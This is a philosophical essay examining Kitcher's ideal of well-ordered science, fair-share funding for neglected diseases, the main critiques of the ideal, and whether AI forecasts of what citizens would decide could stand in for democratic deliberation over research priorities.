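Derivation starts from the roots that people already have, but research sometimes gives them new ones. Before people found dinosaur bones, nobody could wonder why the dinosaurs died out. Discoveries can also change what people value. Kitcher cites Darwin's comment in a letter to a friend that disclosing his theory was "like confessing a murder", and notes that new scientific ideas have led people to abandon beliefs that gave their lives meaning.

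New practical goals can arise in the same way. Kitcher expected the genome project to lead to hundreds or thousands of predictive tests, and expected some people to lose jobs or insurance because of the results. Protecting people from genetic discrimination becomes an urgent goal only when employers and insurers can find out what genes people have.

A defender can plausibly say that these are new forms of old interests, since people have long been curious about the past and have long wanted fair treatment. This is especially plausible for genetic discrimination. But an interest broad enough to cover everything people might come to care about gives a system very little guidance. For example, the question "What was the past like?" covers both the extinction of the dinosaurs and the position of every pebble on a beach a million years ago.

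People could add new roots at the review points that King includes in level 4, but the system would still have to choose which findings to show them. A large project may produce thousands of small surprises between reviews, and only a few would interest anybody. To pick those, the system has to predict what people would care about if they knew more, which it cannot derive from the roots they set at the start.

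### Early choices that make later ones cheaper

Kitcher argues that the questions scientists ask today, and their equipment, categories and even objects of study, depend on what earlier generations wanted. He imagines a chemist who works on the structure of a molecule only because it fascinates him. Earlier chemists studied such molecules to help people who worked in hazardous conditions. The chemist may know nothing about this history, but it has shaped the problem he works on.

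Such a history can mislead a system that considers only current values and costs. Suppose that a study of disease A is worth 20 points, a study of disease B is worth 30, and each costs 10 units of money. A donor then pays for a laboratory that specialises in disease A, which lowers the cost of studying A to 5. Each study of A now yields 4 points per unit of money, while each study of B yields 3. The system will keep choosing A, although a study of B is worth more, and patients with B may remain neglected because researchers neglected them at the start.

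A system that planned further ahead might avoid this. Suppose the first study of B also paid for equipment that later ones need, so that each later study cost 5. With 50 units, the system could do ten studies of A, worth 200 points, or nine of B, worth 270. With only 10 units, it could do two studies of A, worth 40 points, or one of B, worth 30. The better choice therefore depends on how far ahead the system looks. How far it should look is partly a value judgment, because patients who are ill now may not be able to wait for the larger benefit.

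If the system makes the early choices itself, it will have changed the cost of people's options by the time they review its work. They can still change the weights, but if the system considers only current costs, they would have to raise the value of a study of B from 30 points to more than 40 before it switched. To keep control of the agenda, they would need to know about choices like this before the system makes them.

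## Kitcher's ideal procedure for setting the research agenda

Unlike the health ministry in the syphilis example, which gave 60 points to prevention and 40 to cure, a country's citizens have no single set of priorities. Some want cures, some want to know how the universe began, and many have never thought about what research could do for them. Kitcher describes an ideal deliberation in chapter 10 of *Science, Truth, and Democracy*, an imaginary discussion that would turn these wishes into one list of priorities and then into a budget.

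### Why a majority vote is not enough

The simplest democratic standard would be to pursue a project if a majority of citizens, with their current preferences, would vote for it. Kitcher calls this "vulgar democracy". It wouldn't require actual votes, only that committees and agencies choose what the majority would have chosen. He rejects it because people often want things on impulse, or without knowing what the options are. He expects that such voters would turn down much of the research that matters for understanding, favour quick benefits and put most of the money into a few hot topics. Most voters, for example, don't know that a gene-silencing protein is connected to how an egg becomes an animal, so they might reject research on the protein even if they would love to understand how the egg develops.

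He introduces his alternative with the example of a family of five who want to spend a free evening together. Three of them would vote for a horror film, but when the family talks it over, they learn that the youngest would have nightmares and that the bowling alley has reopened. They might all go bowling, which was nobody's first choice, and be happier than if they had followed the vote.

### From private wishes to a common list

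The deliberators know much less about their options than the family does, so they begin with tutoring. They study the significance graphs to learn what each line of research could lead to and why anyone might care. Each deliberator then considers how the research bears on the goals they already had and forms tutored preferences, a list of outcomes with a measure of how strongly they want each one.

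Next the deliberators explain their lists to one another. Kitcher assumes that they respect each other's wishes and want a common list that does not substantially underrepresent anybody. They also know they will make decisions together for a long time, so they can't expect the same people to give way every time. They then revise their preferences again to account for what the others need.

If they all now write the same list, with the same value for each outcome, they have their collective list. If not, each deliberator names every list that he or she would accept as fair, and there are three possibilities:

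- Everyone accepts exactly one list in common. That list wins.
- Everyone accepts several lists in common. The deliberators vote among those.
- No list is acceptable to everyone. The deliberators vote among all the lists that anyone considers fair.

Say Ana would accept lists 1 and 2, Ben lists 2 and 3, and Chloe lists 2 and 4. List 2 wins without a vote, even if all three would have preferred something else. If Chloe would accept only list 4, they have to vote on all four.

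Voting can fail to produce a winner even among ideal deliberators. Suppose a third of them rank three lists in the order 1, 2, 3, a third in the order 2, 3, 1 and a third in the order 3, 1, 2. A majority then prefers list 1 to list 2, list 2 to list 3, and list 3 to list 1, so every list loses to another. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short set of reasonable conditions. Kitcher admits that his procedure may have problems of this sort and hopes they arise only in far-fetched situations. He gives no evidence for this, though people who have listened to each other carefully may be less likely to disagree in ways that cause these problems.

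### From the list to a budget

The deliberators now know which outcomes they want, but not which projects would produce them, so they turn to experts. They identify these experts by following a chain of deference. The people they trust about science in general might defer to certain biologists about parasites, who defer to a smaller group about malaria. Anyone with a personal stake in a project must recuse themselves. The experts estimate the chance that each project will produce each outcome on the list.

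Experts may disagree with each other or be able to give only a range of estimates, and deliberators may disagree about which experts to trust. Kitcher asks for a record of what each group of experts estimates and how many deliberators, knowing the groups' past performance, would rely on that estimate. He does not force these opinions into a single number.

A disinterested arbitrator combines the list with the estimates. For each possible budget, the arbitrator looks for the allocation with the highest expected value among those that respect the moral limits the deliberators have agreed on. The table illustrates this with numbers that are not Kitcher's. Each project costs the same.

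| Project | Value of the outcome | Chance of success | Expected value | Expected value if A's chance is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| B | 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| C | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |

If the budget covers two projects, A and C win with a total of 6.2, against 5.7 for B and C and 5.5 for A and B. If the experts lower their estimate of A's chance to 0.2, the total for A and C falls to 5.2, so B and C win.

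The decision depends on whether A's chance is above 0.25. If experts can say only that it is between 0.2 and 0.3, the arithmetic does not settle the question, so the arbitrator chooses whatever best fits the views of most of the people whom deliberators most often regard as experts. For example, if seven of the ten people most often regarded as experts put the chance at 0.3, A stays on the agenda.

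The arbitrator repeats this for other budgets. With A's chance of success at 0.3, a budget for one project would go to C, with an expected value of 3.2, and a budget for all three would have an expected value of 8.7. The deliberators then choose a budget and an agenda to go with it. Funding B as well as A and C would add 2.5, and they must ask whether the same money would do more good in schools or hospitals. If they cannot agree on the budget, or if the arbitrator has found several agendas that nobody can rank decisively, a majority vote decides.

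Kitcher has the deliberators repeat the procedure when research produces something they can use, because the findings may have changed what they think is important since they chose the agenda. They revise their list, the experts update their estimates, the arbitrator sets out options at different costs, and the deliberators choose a policy. Findings that only satisfy curiosity are simpler to handle, because people just have to pass them on to students and the public.

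The second round also lets deliberators ask what else would serve their goals. One reason for mapping the human genome was to prevent the birth of children with devastating genetic diseases. Kitcher points out that anyone who wants to spare children a very poor quality of life should also think about lead. When he wrote, about a million American children lived in apartments with toxic levels of lead. People already knew how to remove it, but no programme existed to do so.

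### Matching the results of the procedure

Kitcher wants institutions whose results match those of the ideal procedure, but he does not want any country to hold the discussion itself. He thinks a vast public version of it would probably be "an extraordinarily bad idea", because real people deliberate imperfectly and their discussions are costly. In perfectly well-ordered science, these institutions would always lead to the agenda and applications that ideal deliberators would choose, and to the most efficient methods that the deliberators' moral limits allow. He thinks perfection is too much to hope for and would settle for a workable approximation.

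Kitcher compares four ways of setting a real research agenda. Under internal elitism, the scientists in each field decide. Under external elitism, they share the decision with the people who fund the research. He thinks many rich democracies work this way, with scientists continually trying to get the decision to themselves. Under vulgar democracy, representatives of some of the public's interests decide with advice from scientists. Under enlightened democracy, representatives of every fairly widespread point of view decide after scientists have tutored them.

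Enlightened democracy comes closest to the ideal procedure but might not produce the results closest to the ideal. Sceptics say that the tutoring would either take impossibly long or be too brief to change anyone's mind. Kitcher concedes that nobody has the sociological evidence to answer them, but he replies that people should not dismiss the idea before trying some versions of it, perhaps on a small scale.

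Brown sees a tension between Kitcher and Dewey, whose view of democracy Kitcher says he shares. Kitcher appears willing to let an elite decide if its decisions come close enough to the ideal, whereas Dewey would want the public to take part even if the results were worse. By Kitcher's standard, an AI system that reliably chose the same agenda as the ideal deliberators could make science well-ordered without public participation. Defenders of human direction therefore need a reason either to doubt that the system would match the ideal agenda or to value people's participation for its own sake.

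Kitcher would not be satisfied with a research agenda that only happened to match what a tutored public would have wanted. He thinks the genome project probably did match, but much of its support came from exaggerated hopes of quick cures, which are an unreliable way to arrive at a good agenda.

### Whose wishes count

The deliberators represent the citizens of the society that pays for the research. Kitcher leaves open whether each citizen has a representative or like-minded groups have representatives in proportion to their size. How to account for people outside that society is a harder problem. If a rich country decides to study diabetes, it may give up the chance to study malaria, which mostly affects people who live elsewhere.

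Kitcher argues that the deliberators would be wrong to ignore outsiders, partly because the deliberators' own country may owe its wealth to historical accident or past injustice. But he also rejects deliberation among representatives of the whole species, because they might not share democratic ideals or see themselves as part of a common enterprise. He settles on a compromise in which only citizens' representatives decide, after learning what outsiders need and want. The representatives also consider future generations, who have no vote either. He admits that he has not given a compelling defence of this compromise.

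Citizens might deliberate perfectly and still have bad values, so Kitcher distinguishes two senses of well-ordered science. Science is well-ordered in the weak sense if it matches the results of the ideal procedure. It is well-ordered in the strong sense if the society's collective values also match what is objectively good, supposing that anything is. For example, a society's deliberators might be well informed and considerate but see no value in understanding the past, and so fund no palaeontology. Their science could be well-ordered in the weak sense, but if Bishop and Trout are right that knowledge of the world's structure is valuable in itself, it might not be in the strong sense. Kitcher would say that these people had organised their research as well as anyone could expect, given their limited understanding of what is good. He accepts that the weak standard alone could be too conservative,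 since it might rule out research that would expose a society's prejudices.

According to Brown, Kitcher's 2011 book, *Science in a Democratic Society*, expands the ideal conversation to include all human beings, present and future, and perhaps sentient animals. The participants engage fully with one another and aim to give everyone a serious and equal opportunity for a worthwhile life. The reviewer of the earlier book in *Issues in Science and Technology* worried that nothing in its procedure would stop the deliberators from choosing a policy that helped everyone except the very worst off. The new version partly answers that worry, but it builds in a moral aim that the deliberators might otherwise have rejected.

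The 2011 book also changes where significance comes from. In 2001, scientists could work out what was significant from practical goals and natural curiosity, and the deliberators' moral and political values came in afterwards. In 2011, the significant problems are those that participants in the ideal conversation would single out, and significance graphs only help to explain how problems are connected. An adviser, whether a scientist or an AI system, could still tell deliberators what a project might lead to, but could not tell them how significant it was without predicting what they would conclude. Kitcher also wants certification to rest on value judgments that participants in the ideal conversation would endorse.

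### How real agendas fall short

Kitcher thinks people can recognise typical ways in which a real agenda falls short of the ideal one, although he does not think anyone can calculate how far short it falls. One typical failure is inadequate representation, in which research systematically neglects the interests of some group.

Politicians and companies may not prevent this, although optimists expect them to because a group with an unmet need is a source of votes or sales. Suppose a minority makes up 5% of the voters in each of 100 districts. Candidates can usually win without its votes, although the same people could elect five representatives if they all lived in five districts. A company will also ignore them if it would cost too much to start developing what they need.

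Early neglect can perpetuate itself, as in the example of diseases A and B. Kitcher calls this the Nonrepresentational Ratchet and illustrates it with the contraceptive pill. He supposes that before the research began, men would have preferred a pill for women and women would have preferred a pill for men, and that the people who set the agenda ignored most women's wishes. The pill for women then had a head start, so even if both kinds later received about equal resources, a pill for men would probably cost more and have worse side effects.

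Suppose a woman values a pill for men at 10 and a pill for women at 8. If each had drawbacks of 3, she would choose the pill for men, for a net value of 7 rather than 5. But if the pill for men has drawbacks of 6 because less research has gone into it, its net value is only 4, so she chooses the pill for women. This is the best choice available to her, but she never gets the option she wanted, which was a pill for men with drawbacks of 3. Anyone who judged women's preferences by sales would conclude that researchers had served them well. Kitcher calls the example controversial and says that sociologists would have to find out whether this is what happened.

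Kitcher calls the opposite failure the tyranny of the ignorant, in which a field loses support because most people do not know what makes its questions significant. Scientists who lose their funding are quick to blame public ignorance. Kitcher warns that their disappointment is weak evidence of it, since a well-informed public might also have refused to fund them. The cancellation of the superconducting supercollider, for instance, does not by itself show that politicians or voters misunderstood physics.

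### Neglected diseases

Medical research allows a rougher but more measurable test. Reiss and Kitcher (2009), in *Biomedical Research, Neglected Diseases, and Well-Ordered Science*, propose a "fair-share" principle, which they consider a necessary condition for well-ordered science. If diseases are about equally tractable, the world's research money should be divided among them in proportion to the suffering each causes. For example, a respiratory infection that causes twice as much suffering as an equally tractable cancer should get about twice as much money.

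The fair-shares principle does not follow directly from the arbitrator's rule. If each extra dollar spent on a disease reduced suffering by the same amount as the last, and a dollar did more good against the infection than against the cancer, the arbitrator would give all the money to the infection. A two-to-one split has the highest expected value if returns diminish in a particular way, for example if each doubling of the money spent on a disease removes the same additional percentage of its burden. Otherwise the case for fair shares has to depend partly on fairness to the people who have the cancer.

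The principle also counts suffering equally wherever it occurs. Under the 2001 procedure, a rich country's deliberators would hear about malaria but could still put their own citizens first. The wider conversation in the 2011 book supports the principle better.

Researchers usually measure the burden of a disease in disability-adjusted life years, or DALYs, which combine the years people lose by dying early with the years they lose to illness and disability. Reiss and Kitcher give these figures for 2001:

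| Condition | Burden (millions of DALYs) | Research spending (millions of dollars) | Dollars per DALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malaria | 46.5 | 288 | 6 |
| Tuberculosis | 34.7 | 378 | 11 |
| Cardiovascular disease | 148.2 | 9,402 | 63 |
| Diabetes | 16.2 | 1,653 | 102 |
| All conditions | 1,470 | 105,900 | 72 |

At the average rate of 72 dollars per DALY, malaria would have received about 3.3 billion dollars, more than eleven times what it got.

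The best-known version of the complaint is the 10/90 gap. In *The 10/90 Gap*, Jupp states it on behalf of the Global Forum for Health Research: less than 10% of the 73 billion dollars spent on health research each year goes to 90% of the world's health problems. This is more a slogan than a measurement, and researchers have disputed its empirical basis. Reiss and Kitcher use more specific figures from the Forum, but these are not entirely consistent either. They report that malaria, pneumonia, diarrhoea and tuberculosis cause 21% of the global disease burden and receive 0.31% of the funds, yet in the table malaria and tuberculosis alone receive about 0.6%. The gap is very large on either figure.

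Reiss and Kitcher attribute this to poor people being unable to pay enough to make a drug profitable. They use an estimate that a new drug costs $800 million to develop, though they suspect this is too high. If 10 million people have a disease and each can afford $10 a year, a drug for it would bring in at most $100 million a year. Reiss and Kitcher call a disease neglected if a year's revenue from all its sufferers would not cover the cost of development. This test is crude because companies sell a drug for many years, but many sufferers could not pay even $10 a year. For example, 88% of people with leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease, live on less than $2 a day.

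Spending on these diseases has recently fallen. Impact Global Health's *Smart Decisions* (2025) reports that worldwide funding for research and development on neglected diseases was $4.17 billion in 2023, nearly $650 million below its 2018 peak. HIV, malaria and tuberculosis received 80% of the money that went to specific diseases, while trachoma, an eye infection that can cause blindness, received nothing. Even tuberculosis received only $806 million, though countries had agreed at the United Nations on a target of $5 billion a year (TB Alliance, *Funding for TB and Neglected Disease Research Must Increase to Realize Promise of New Technologies*, 2025). Total funding fell by nearly another $97 million in 2024, the third consecutive annual fall, according to PATH's *Health R&D financing in Africa*.

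Publication counts look more hopeful at first. Schmallenbach, Bley and colleagues (2025), in *Global distribution of research efforts, disease burden, and impact of US public funding withdrawal*, matched 8.6 million papers to 16 broad categories of disease. Their measure of the mismatch between the categories' shares of papers and their shares of the disease burden fell by about half between 1999 and 2019.

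To find out why, they recalculated the trend as if researchers had kept the same priorities since 1999, and it barely changed. When they held the burden of disease constant, the improvement disappeared. So the gap narrowed because infectious diseases declined, while researchers hardly changed what they studied. Schmallenbach and colleagues expect the gap to widen by a third over the next two decades unless people deliberately realign research with health needs. Their study counts papers rather than funding, and its categories are too broad to show the neglect of a single disease such as trachoma. A preprint, *Medical research responds better to disease burden and health shocks, yet global disparities persist*, takes a more favourable view of how research responds to need, based on data from 204 countries and territories.

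Research can change direction quickly, though. When COVID-19 threatened rich countries as well as poor ones, the share of papers on respiratory infections and tuberculosis, the category that includes the disease, rose from 3% in 2019 to between 12% and 14% in the next two years.

A disease can also look intractable because so few people have studied it, in which case the fair-share principle's exception for hard problems would justify neglecting it further. Reiss and Kitcher partly address this. They accept that Chagas disease, a parasitic infection common in poor rural areas of Latin America, might deserve less than its share because its biology is difficult. But they say that every disease above some low threshold of size needs enough research to give it a chance of becoming tractable.

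To pay for more of this research, they propose shorter and narrower patents in the United States, along with a public institute to fund and coordinate work on diseases of the poor. The institute could also support measures that no company can patent, such as keeping dogs out of houses where Chagas disease spreads. They estimate that patients would save nearly 65 billion dollars a year if cheap generic drugs grew from 20% to 80% of the American market. Half of that would be more than seven times what the world spent on neglected-disease research in 2023.

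But Impact Global Health reports that governments' share of the funding fell to a record low of 63% in 2023, mostly because of American cuts, while philanthropists, chiefly the Gates Foundation, gave $929 million. Voters did not choose the foundation's priorities, so its funding is a form of external elitism, but it probably brings spending closer to fair shares than governments and companies would on their own. That is an advantage by Kitcher's standard, though the standard also requires reliability, and none of these funders paid for research on trachoma that year.

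## Whether the ideal agenda can be known or justified

Reiss and Kitcher say that well-ordered science must give each disease its fair share of research money. Nobody has held the ideal deliberation, so they are predicting what imaginary people would decide. Kitcher's standard depends on such predictions. His critics doubt that anyone can know what the deliberators would decide, and some doubt that the decision would have any authority even if it were known.

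### Ideal answers and ideal procedures

*Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem* (Larroulet Philippi, 2019) distinguishes ideal answers, which state what to aim for, from ideal procedures, which state how to decide. The philosopher John Rawls's principles of justice are an ideal answer to what a just society looks like. Rawls derived them by imagining people who choose principles without knowing their own place in society, but a reader who accepts the principles doesn't need the imaginary choice and could have reached them by another argument. Democracy is an ideal procedure for settling who should govern. Nobody can work out the winner from the idea of a free and fair election, so a country that wants to follow the ideal has to hold an election.

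Kitcher asks only that the real research agenda match the one ideal deliberators would choose. This standard can guide only people who know what the deliberators would choose, and Larroulet Philippi argues that nobody can know this.

Rawls designed his imaginary choice to be predictable. His choosers know nothing about their own circumstances, look after their own interests and all want the same basic goods, so they have the same preferences. They choose from a short list of principles. This turns the choice into a problem in decision theory, like choosing between bets without knowing the odds. Philosophers still dispute whether the choosers would pick Rawls's principles.

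Kitcher's deliberators have none of these simplifications. In the 2011 version, they represent all of humanity, present and future, and their wishes differ. They must list every project worth supporting and decide how much support each should get. Kitcher admits in that book that it is often "hard to predict" what they would decide.

### Fair shares as a test case

Kitcher offers the fair-share principle as an example of a verdict that people can work out. Larroulet Philippi replies that it covers only one field. Suffering gives funders a common measure for comparing diseases, but not for comparing a malaria drug with a better way to teach reading or a map of distant galaxies. Well-being might serve as a wider measure, but Kitcher ties each person's well-being to their own preferences, so a funder would have to know everyone's preferences to use it.

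A more damaging problem is that deliberators might reject the principle even for medicine. They might prioritise the diseases of the worst-off, even if other diseases cause more suffering in total. They might also disagree about tractability, because many societies hold that everyone has an equal claim to health, however expensive their illness is to treat. Which illness a person gets is usually a matter of luck.

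Suppose that diseases X and Y cause equal suffering and that a funder has 90 million dollars for them. Each million spent on X brings 1 point of relief, and each million spent on Y brings 2. The figures are invented, but they show how far apart reasonable principles can be:

| Principle | Money for X (millions) | Money for Y (millions) | Total relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most relief in total | 0 | 90 | 180 |
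| Equal effort | 45 | 45 | 135 |
| Equal expected results | 60 | 30 | 120 |

Considerate and well-informed people could endorse any of these, and nothing in Kitcher's description of the deliberators shows which one they would choose.

A government could convene a mini-public, a small group of citizens who study and discuss a question, instead of guessing the ideal verdict. Larroulet Philippi doubts that this would reveal the verdict, because the group would have to resemble the ideal deliberators fairly closely. Its members would need a wide understanding of the lines of research and would have to be dedicated to one another's wishes. They would also have to represent every interest that research affects, anywhere in the world and at any time in the future. Fifty people who meet for a few weekends can do these things only to a small degree.

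### How far Kitcher's defence goes

Kitcher (2002), in *Reply to Helen Longino*, distinguishes the ideal the sciences aim for from a procedure for working towards it. He says that finding the procedure requires much empirical knowledge that he lacks, and invites social scientists to help. In his 2011 book, he adds that without some idea of the destination, attempts to improve matters would be "leaps in the dark".

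This is a good answer to critics who complain that Kitcher has not designed a funding agency, but it does not answer Larroulet Philippi, whose complaint is about the goal itself. People can start working toward a goal without knowing how to reach it, but they have to know what the goal is.

Larroulet Philippi also uses the economist Amartya Sen's argument that people can recognise improvements without knowing the perfect end state. For example, we can tell that less gender discrimination makes a society more just without knowing what a perfectly just society looks like. Knowing the end state also may not be enough to rank the alternatives. Suppose the ideal agenda gives malaria 10% of the budget and tuberculosis 5%. One real agenda gives malaria 10% and tuberculosis nothing, and another gives malaria 7% and tuberculosis 3%. Each falls short by a total of five percentage points, and we can't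 tell from the ideal alone which is better.

Sen's argument helps Kitcher in one respect. If people can recognise improvements without a complete ideal, they may also know part of the deliberators' verdict without knowing the rest. For example, under most of the principles that deliberators might adopt, malaria would have received more than its small share of research money in 2001. Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, rejects Kitcher's ideal but agrees that the neglect of some diseases of the poor would probably fail any plausible test of equality.

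Kitcher makes a similar point against the charge that his standard is "toothless" because it could approve almost anything. He accepts that the standard might permit several agendas, but says it would rule out research that greatly benefits one part of society while harming others. He says it would usually also rule out an agenda that ignored either practical needs or understanding.

Nobody can know the complete ideal agenda, but people can know some things about it. This partial knowledge gives Kitcher's account only limited support. If neglecting malaria is wrong under every reasonable principle, a critic of current funding can cite those principles without appealing to the deliberators. The deliberators would be most useful where reasonable principles conflict, but that is also where their verdict is hardest to predict.

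### Curiosity and full information

Magnus argues that Kitcher's ideal deliberation may have no verdict on basic research. He compares Kitcher's ideal with full-information theories of well-being, which define a good life for someone as the life she would prefer if she knew about every life she could live. The philosopher David Sobel objects to these theories that people's choices make sense within the story of their own lives, and that someone who compares whole lives from outside has no such story. Kitcher avoids this version of the problem because his deliberators choose research priorities from within their own lives.

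But Magnus describes people who could not take part and remain themselves. One is a religious zealot who believes that science is the enemy of faith and would dismiss everything the experts told him. An ideal version of him who believed the experts might lose his faith, and would then have to help decide whether the actual zealot should hear about the findings. Another is a devotee of astrology whose whole identity depends on it. If she accepted that Mercury is a ball of hot rock, she would no longer be the person she was supposed to represent.

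Magnus concludes that ideal deliberation has to exclude these two people, and he does not think this is a great loss. Excluding them is still awkward for Kitcher, who wants the procedure to include the views of every member of society.

Deliberators who are more like ordinary people cause a different difficulty, because their curiosity can depend on circumstances. If a farmer explains that a blight is killing bananas, anyone who eats bananas can see the problem, whenever the farmer speaks. But as Magnus points out, whether students become curious about a subject can depend on how the teacher presents it, whether the class is before or after lunch and whether the room is warm. Kitcher does not specify such details of the deliberation. If the deliberators would fund research on early hominids after a lively morning talk and research on deep-sea worms after a dull one, there is no single agenda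 that they would choose.

Kitcher's distinction between the ideal and the means of reaching it does not help here, because the ideal has no definite content. He would do better to accept a range of agendas. If the deliberators met a hundred times and heard about the possible projects in a different order each time, they might always fund research on the origin of life and never pay anyone to count the letter "e" in a library. The first project would then belong on the agenda and the second would not. But a project they funded 55 times would remain undecided, and funders have to make many such choices. Magnus says, for instance, that the ideal cannot specify how to divide money between space exploration and particle physics.

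He suggests that Kitcher could apply the ideal only to research with practical aims and let people's actual curiosity direct the rest. Or Kitcher could treat it as a regulative ideal, which reminds people what to consider, instead of a constitutive one, which defines the right agenda. The regulative version seems better, because practical and basic research often compete for the same money and someone has to divide it between them. People could still object when research on mild complaints crowds out research on severe ones. But Kitcher would have to stop saying that the deliberators' verdict defines what the agenda should be.

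### Research that companies pay for

In *Science and the Common Good*, her review of Kitcher's book, the philosopher Helen Longino noted that private companies fund more and more research and asked on what grounds "privatized research could be brought under the umbrella of well-orderedness". According to Larroulet Philippi, Manuela Fernández Pinto later developed in more detail the criticism that the ideal is too far from actual conditions to guide policy.

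Kitcher calls Longino's question "somewhat peculiar". He thinks anyone committed to well-ordered science should strenuously resist the privatisation of research, because markets respond to the untutored preferences of the rich and powerful. As a result, he says, more research goes into reducing obesity or stopping hair loss than into finding a vaccine for tuberculosis. He considers it a strength of his ideal that it gives grounds for condemning this imbalance.

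Condemnation provides only a little guidance. A government that cannot do without drug companies still has to decide whether to change patent law, subsidise neglected research or do the work itself. Reiss and Kitcher's later proposal for narrower patents and a public institute shows that the ideal can inspire specific reforms. Its details came from estimates of drug costs and prices, which supports Kitcher's claim that empirical research has to supply the means.

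Commercial research also makes the ideal verdict harder to know. Fernández Pinto (2020), in *Open Science for private Interests?*, argues that intellectual property rights give companies control over the research they fund. Companies have used this control to conceal results that mattered to science and society, and to restrict other people's research. She mentions industry obstruction of research on smoking, drugs and climate change. Kitcher can stipulate that ideal deliberators would have complete information, so concealment would not change their decision. But real people trying to work out what the deliberators would decide don't have the results that companies conceal.

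### Why an imaginary decision should matter

Even if someone discovered what the deliberators would decide, Kitcher would need to explain why science should match it. In 2001 he relied on the fact that his readers live in societies that accept democratic ideals. Keren replies that this is not enough, because everyone also values truth, and Kitcher himself argues that this does not make truth as such the goal of science. We need to know why democracy is valuable and whether those reasons apply to a decision that nobody actually makes.

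Some of the reasons concern democracy's effects. John Stuart Mill thought that taking part in public decisions improves citizens' characters, but citizens do not take part in an imaginary vote. Other philosophers argue that democracies tend to choose better policies. Condorcet's jury theorem, for example, shows that if voters judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, the majority of a large group is very likely to be right. With 101 voters who are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time. Keren grants that we can imagine a vote that meets these conditions perfectly, but this would not help us choose a policy because we are bad at predicting how such a vote would turn out. He adds that if people could get the benefits of democracy by consulting an imaginary vote, this would be a strong argument against holding real ones.

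Keren also rejects arguments from equality, though they look more promising for Kitcher. If everyone has an equal right to property, people may spend their own money on research that no majority would choose. If everyone's well-being counts equally, scientists should sometimes have more say than others. A scientist who has devoted her life to a question that matters only for understanding has more at stake in whether the research continues than someone who never thinks about it.

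Kitcher has replies to both arguments. A standard for judging an agenda does not force anyone to follow it. We can say that a billionaire's money would do more good fighting malaria than searching for alien life, and still let the billionaire decide how to spend it. Kitcher's distinction between ideals and means supports this reply, since he has not proposed that anyone enforce the verdict. As for the scientists, ideal deliberators listen to one another and adjust their preferences, so they could give extra weight to someone whose life's work is at stake.

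Keren has a more general argument, which these replies do not answer. People who share power equally might adopt a moral principle and then derive the research agenda from it, without deliberating further about particular projects. Keren also applies this argument to Kitcher's later work. By 2011 Kitcher held that people should settle questions of value in general by ideal deliberation among all humanity. But if the deliberators endorsed utilitarianism, for example, the best agenda would be the one that produced the most well-being, whether or not they would have picked it. Kitcher could reply that deliberators who accepted the principle would also choose the agenda that follows from it. But then the principle would justify the agenda, and the deliberation would only be a way of finding it.

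Keren therefore gives the deliberation a smaller role, as a source of evidence. If a funder's priorities differ from those that informed and considerate people would approve, the funder may have overlooked somebody's interests and should review its choices. This use of the idea is sensible and doesn't assume that the deliberators are always right, but it does require some knowledge of what they would approve.

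### Predicting the verdict with AI

These objections predate language models that can answer questions in the voice of almost any kind of person. A model that could predict what informed citizens would choose might give Kitcher the knowledge that his critics say he lacks. It could use many facts about how real people reason that are not in Kitcher's description of the procedure. Its predictions might show, for instance, that people who discuss hard-to-treat diseases at length usually come to favour equal effort.

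"Predicting what people would choose" could mean predicting how they would answer a survey today, how they would answer after a real discussion, or what ideal deliberators would decide. Researchers can check a model's predictions of the first two by asking people, but they cannot check the third directly because the ideal deliberation never takes place.

A model's success at forecasting surveys would be weak evidence that it can predict how deliberation changes people's views. Suppose 1,000 citizens rate 20 research goals from 0 to 100, discuss them for a weekend and then rate them again. Seventeen of the average ratings stay the same and three move by 15 points. A model that just repeated the first average ratings would be wrong by only 2.25 points on average, although it had failed to predict any of the changes. A fair test would measure whether a model does better than this. It would also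 measure errors for small groups separately, since a model could predict the national average accurately while misjudging a minority whose needs researchers already neglect.

Small errors can also change an agenda. In the earlier example of the arbitrator's choice, project A, with a 30% chance of success, narrowly beat project B for the last place in the budget. If a model predicted that deliberators would value A's outcome at 10 points but they would actually value it at 8, A's expected value would be 2.4 instead of 3.0, and B, at 2.5, should have been funded.

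Researchers could try to estimate what an ideal discussion would conclude by studying how groups' priorities change as real discussions improve. They might give some groups more time, better information and a wider range of members. If priorities changed less and less with each improvement, it would be reasonable to guess where they would settle, much as physicists estimate how an object would move without friction by reducing the friction in steps. This would partly answer Larroulet Philippi's objection to mini-publics, because the groups would no longer have to resemble the ideal closely. But priorities might not settle, and no experiment can include people who have not been born.

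AI offers less help with Magnus's objection. If the verdict depends on the order in which people hear about projects, even a perfect model could only produce a range of verdicts. A funder could still use that range to see which projects fare well regardless of order. But the model might be sensitive to order in ways that people are not, so researchers would have to compare it with real groups.

Accurate prediction would also weaken Keren's argument about the effects of democracy, which relies on people being bad at predicting what an ideal vote would decide. If machines became good at it, his warning would become relevant, because an imaginary vote might deliver some of the benefits of a real one. A defender of real deliberation would need a reason that did not depend on better results.

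### Whether a forecast can replace a decision

Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, assume for the sake of argument that AI outperforms people at the core tasks of science. They consider the objection that an AI which understood human values perfectly should choose the research questions. They welcome AI that combines people's preferences and proposes agendas, but argue that even a perfect prediction of what people would decide could not replace their deliberation. If an AI could predict an election with certainty, the election would still be necessary, because the result gets its authority from citizens who deliberate and vote. In their view, decisions about research priorities get their authority in the same way.

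Heidari and Mohseni cite Kitcher's 2001 book for the view that deliberation among the people affected settles what is significant. But Kitcher defends an ideal answer in that book, while their argument favours an ideal procedure. A reliable forecast of that answer would satisfy Kitcher. For Heidari and Mohseni, an agenda that matched the ideal perfectly could still lack authority, which brings them closer to Dewey than to Kitcher.

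Their analogy is persuasive about authority. A perfect forecast of the ideal verdict would have a weaker claim to authority than a perfect election forecast, because it predicts what citizens would choose if they were better informed and more considerate, not what they are actually about to choose. Few people would accept an unelected president on the grounds that voters would have chosen her if they had read every manifesto, though they might take a forecast of that choice as good evidence that she was the best candidate. Similarly, a forecast could be good evidence about which research agenda is best without giving anyone the right to impose it.

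Whether research priorities need this kind of authority is less clear. Unlike the laws a president signs, a grant to study worms binds hardly anyone. Foundations and agencies already choose projects without asking the public about each one. Heidari and Mohseni reply that the shortcomings of current practice are a reason to make it more inclusive. They also accept that people can delegate routine choices and reserve deliberation for important ones, as legislatures do.

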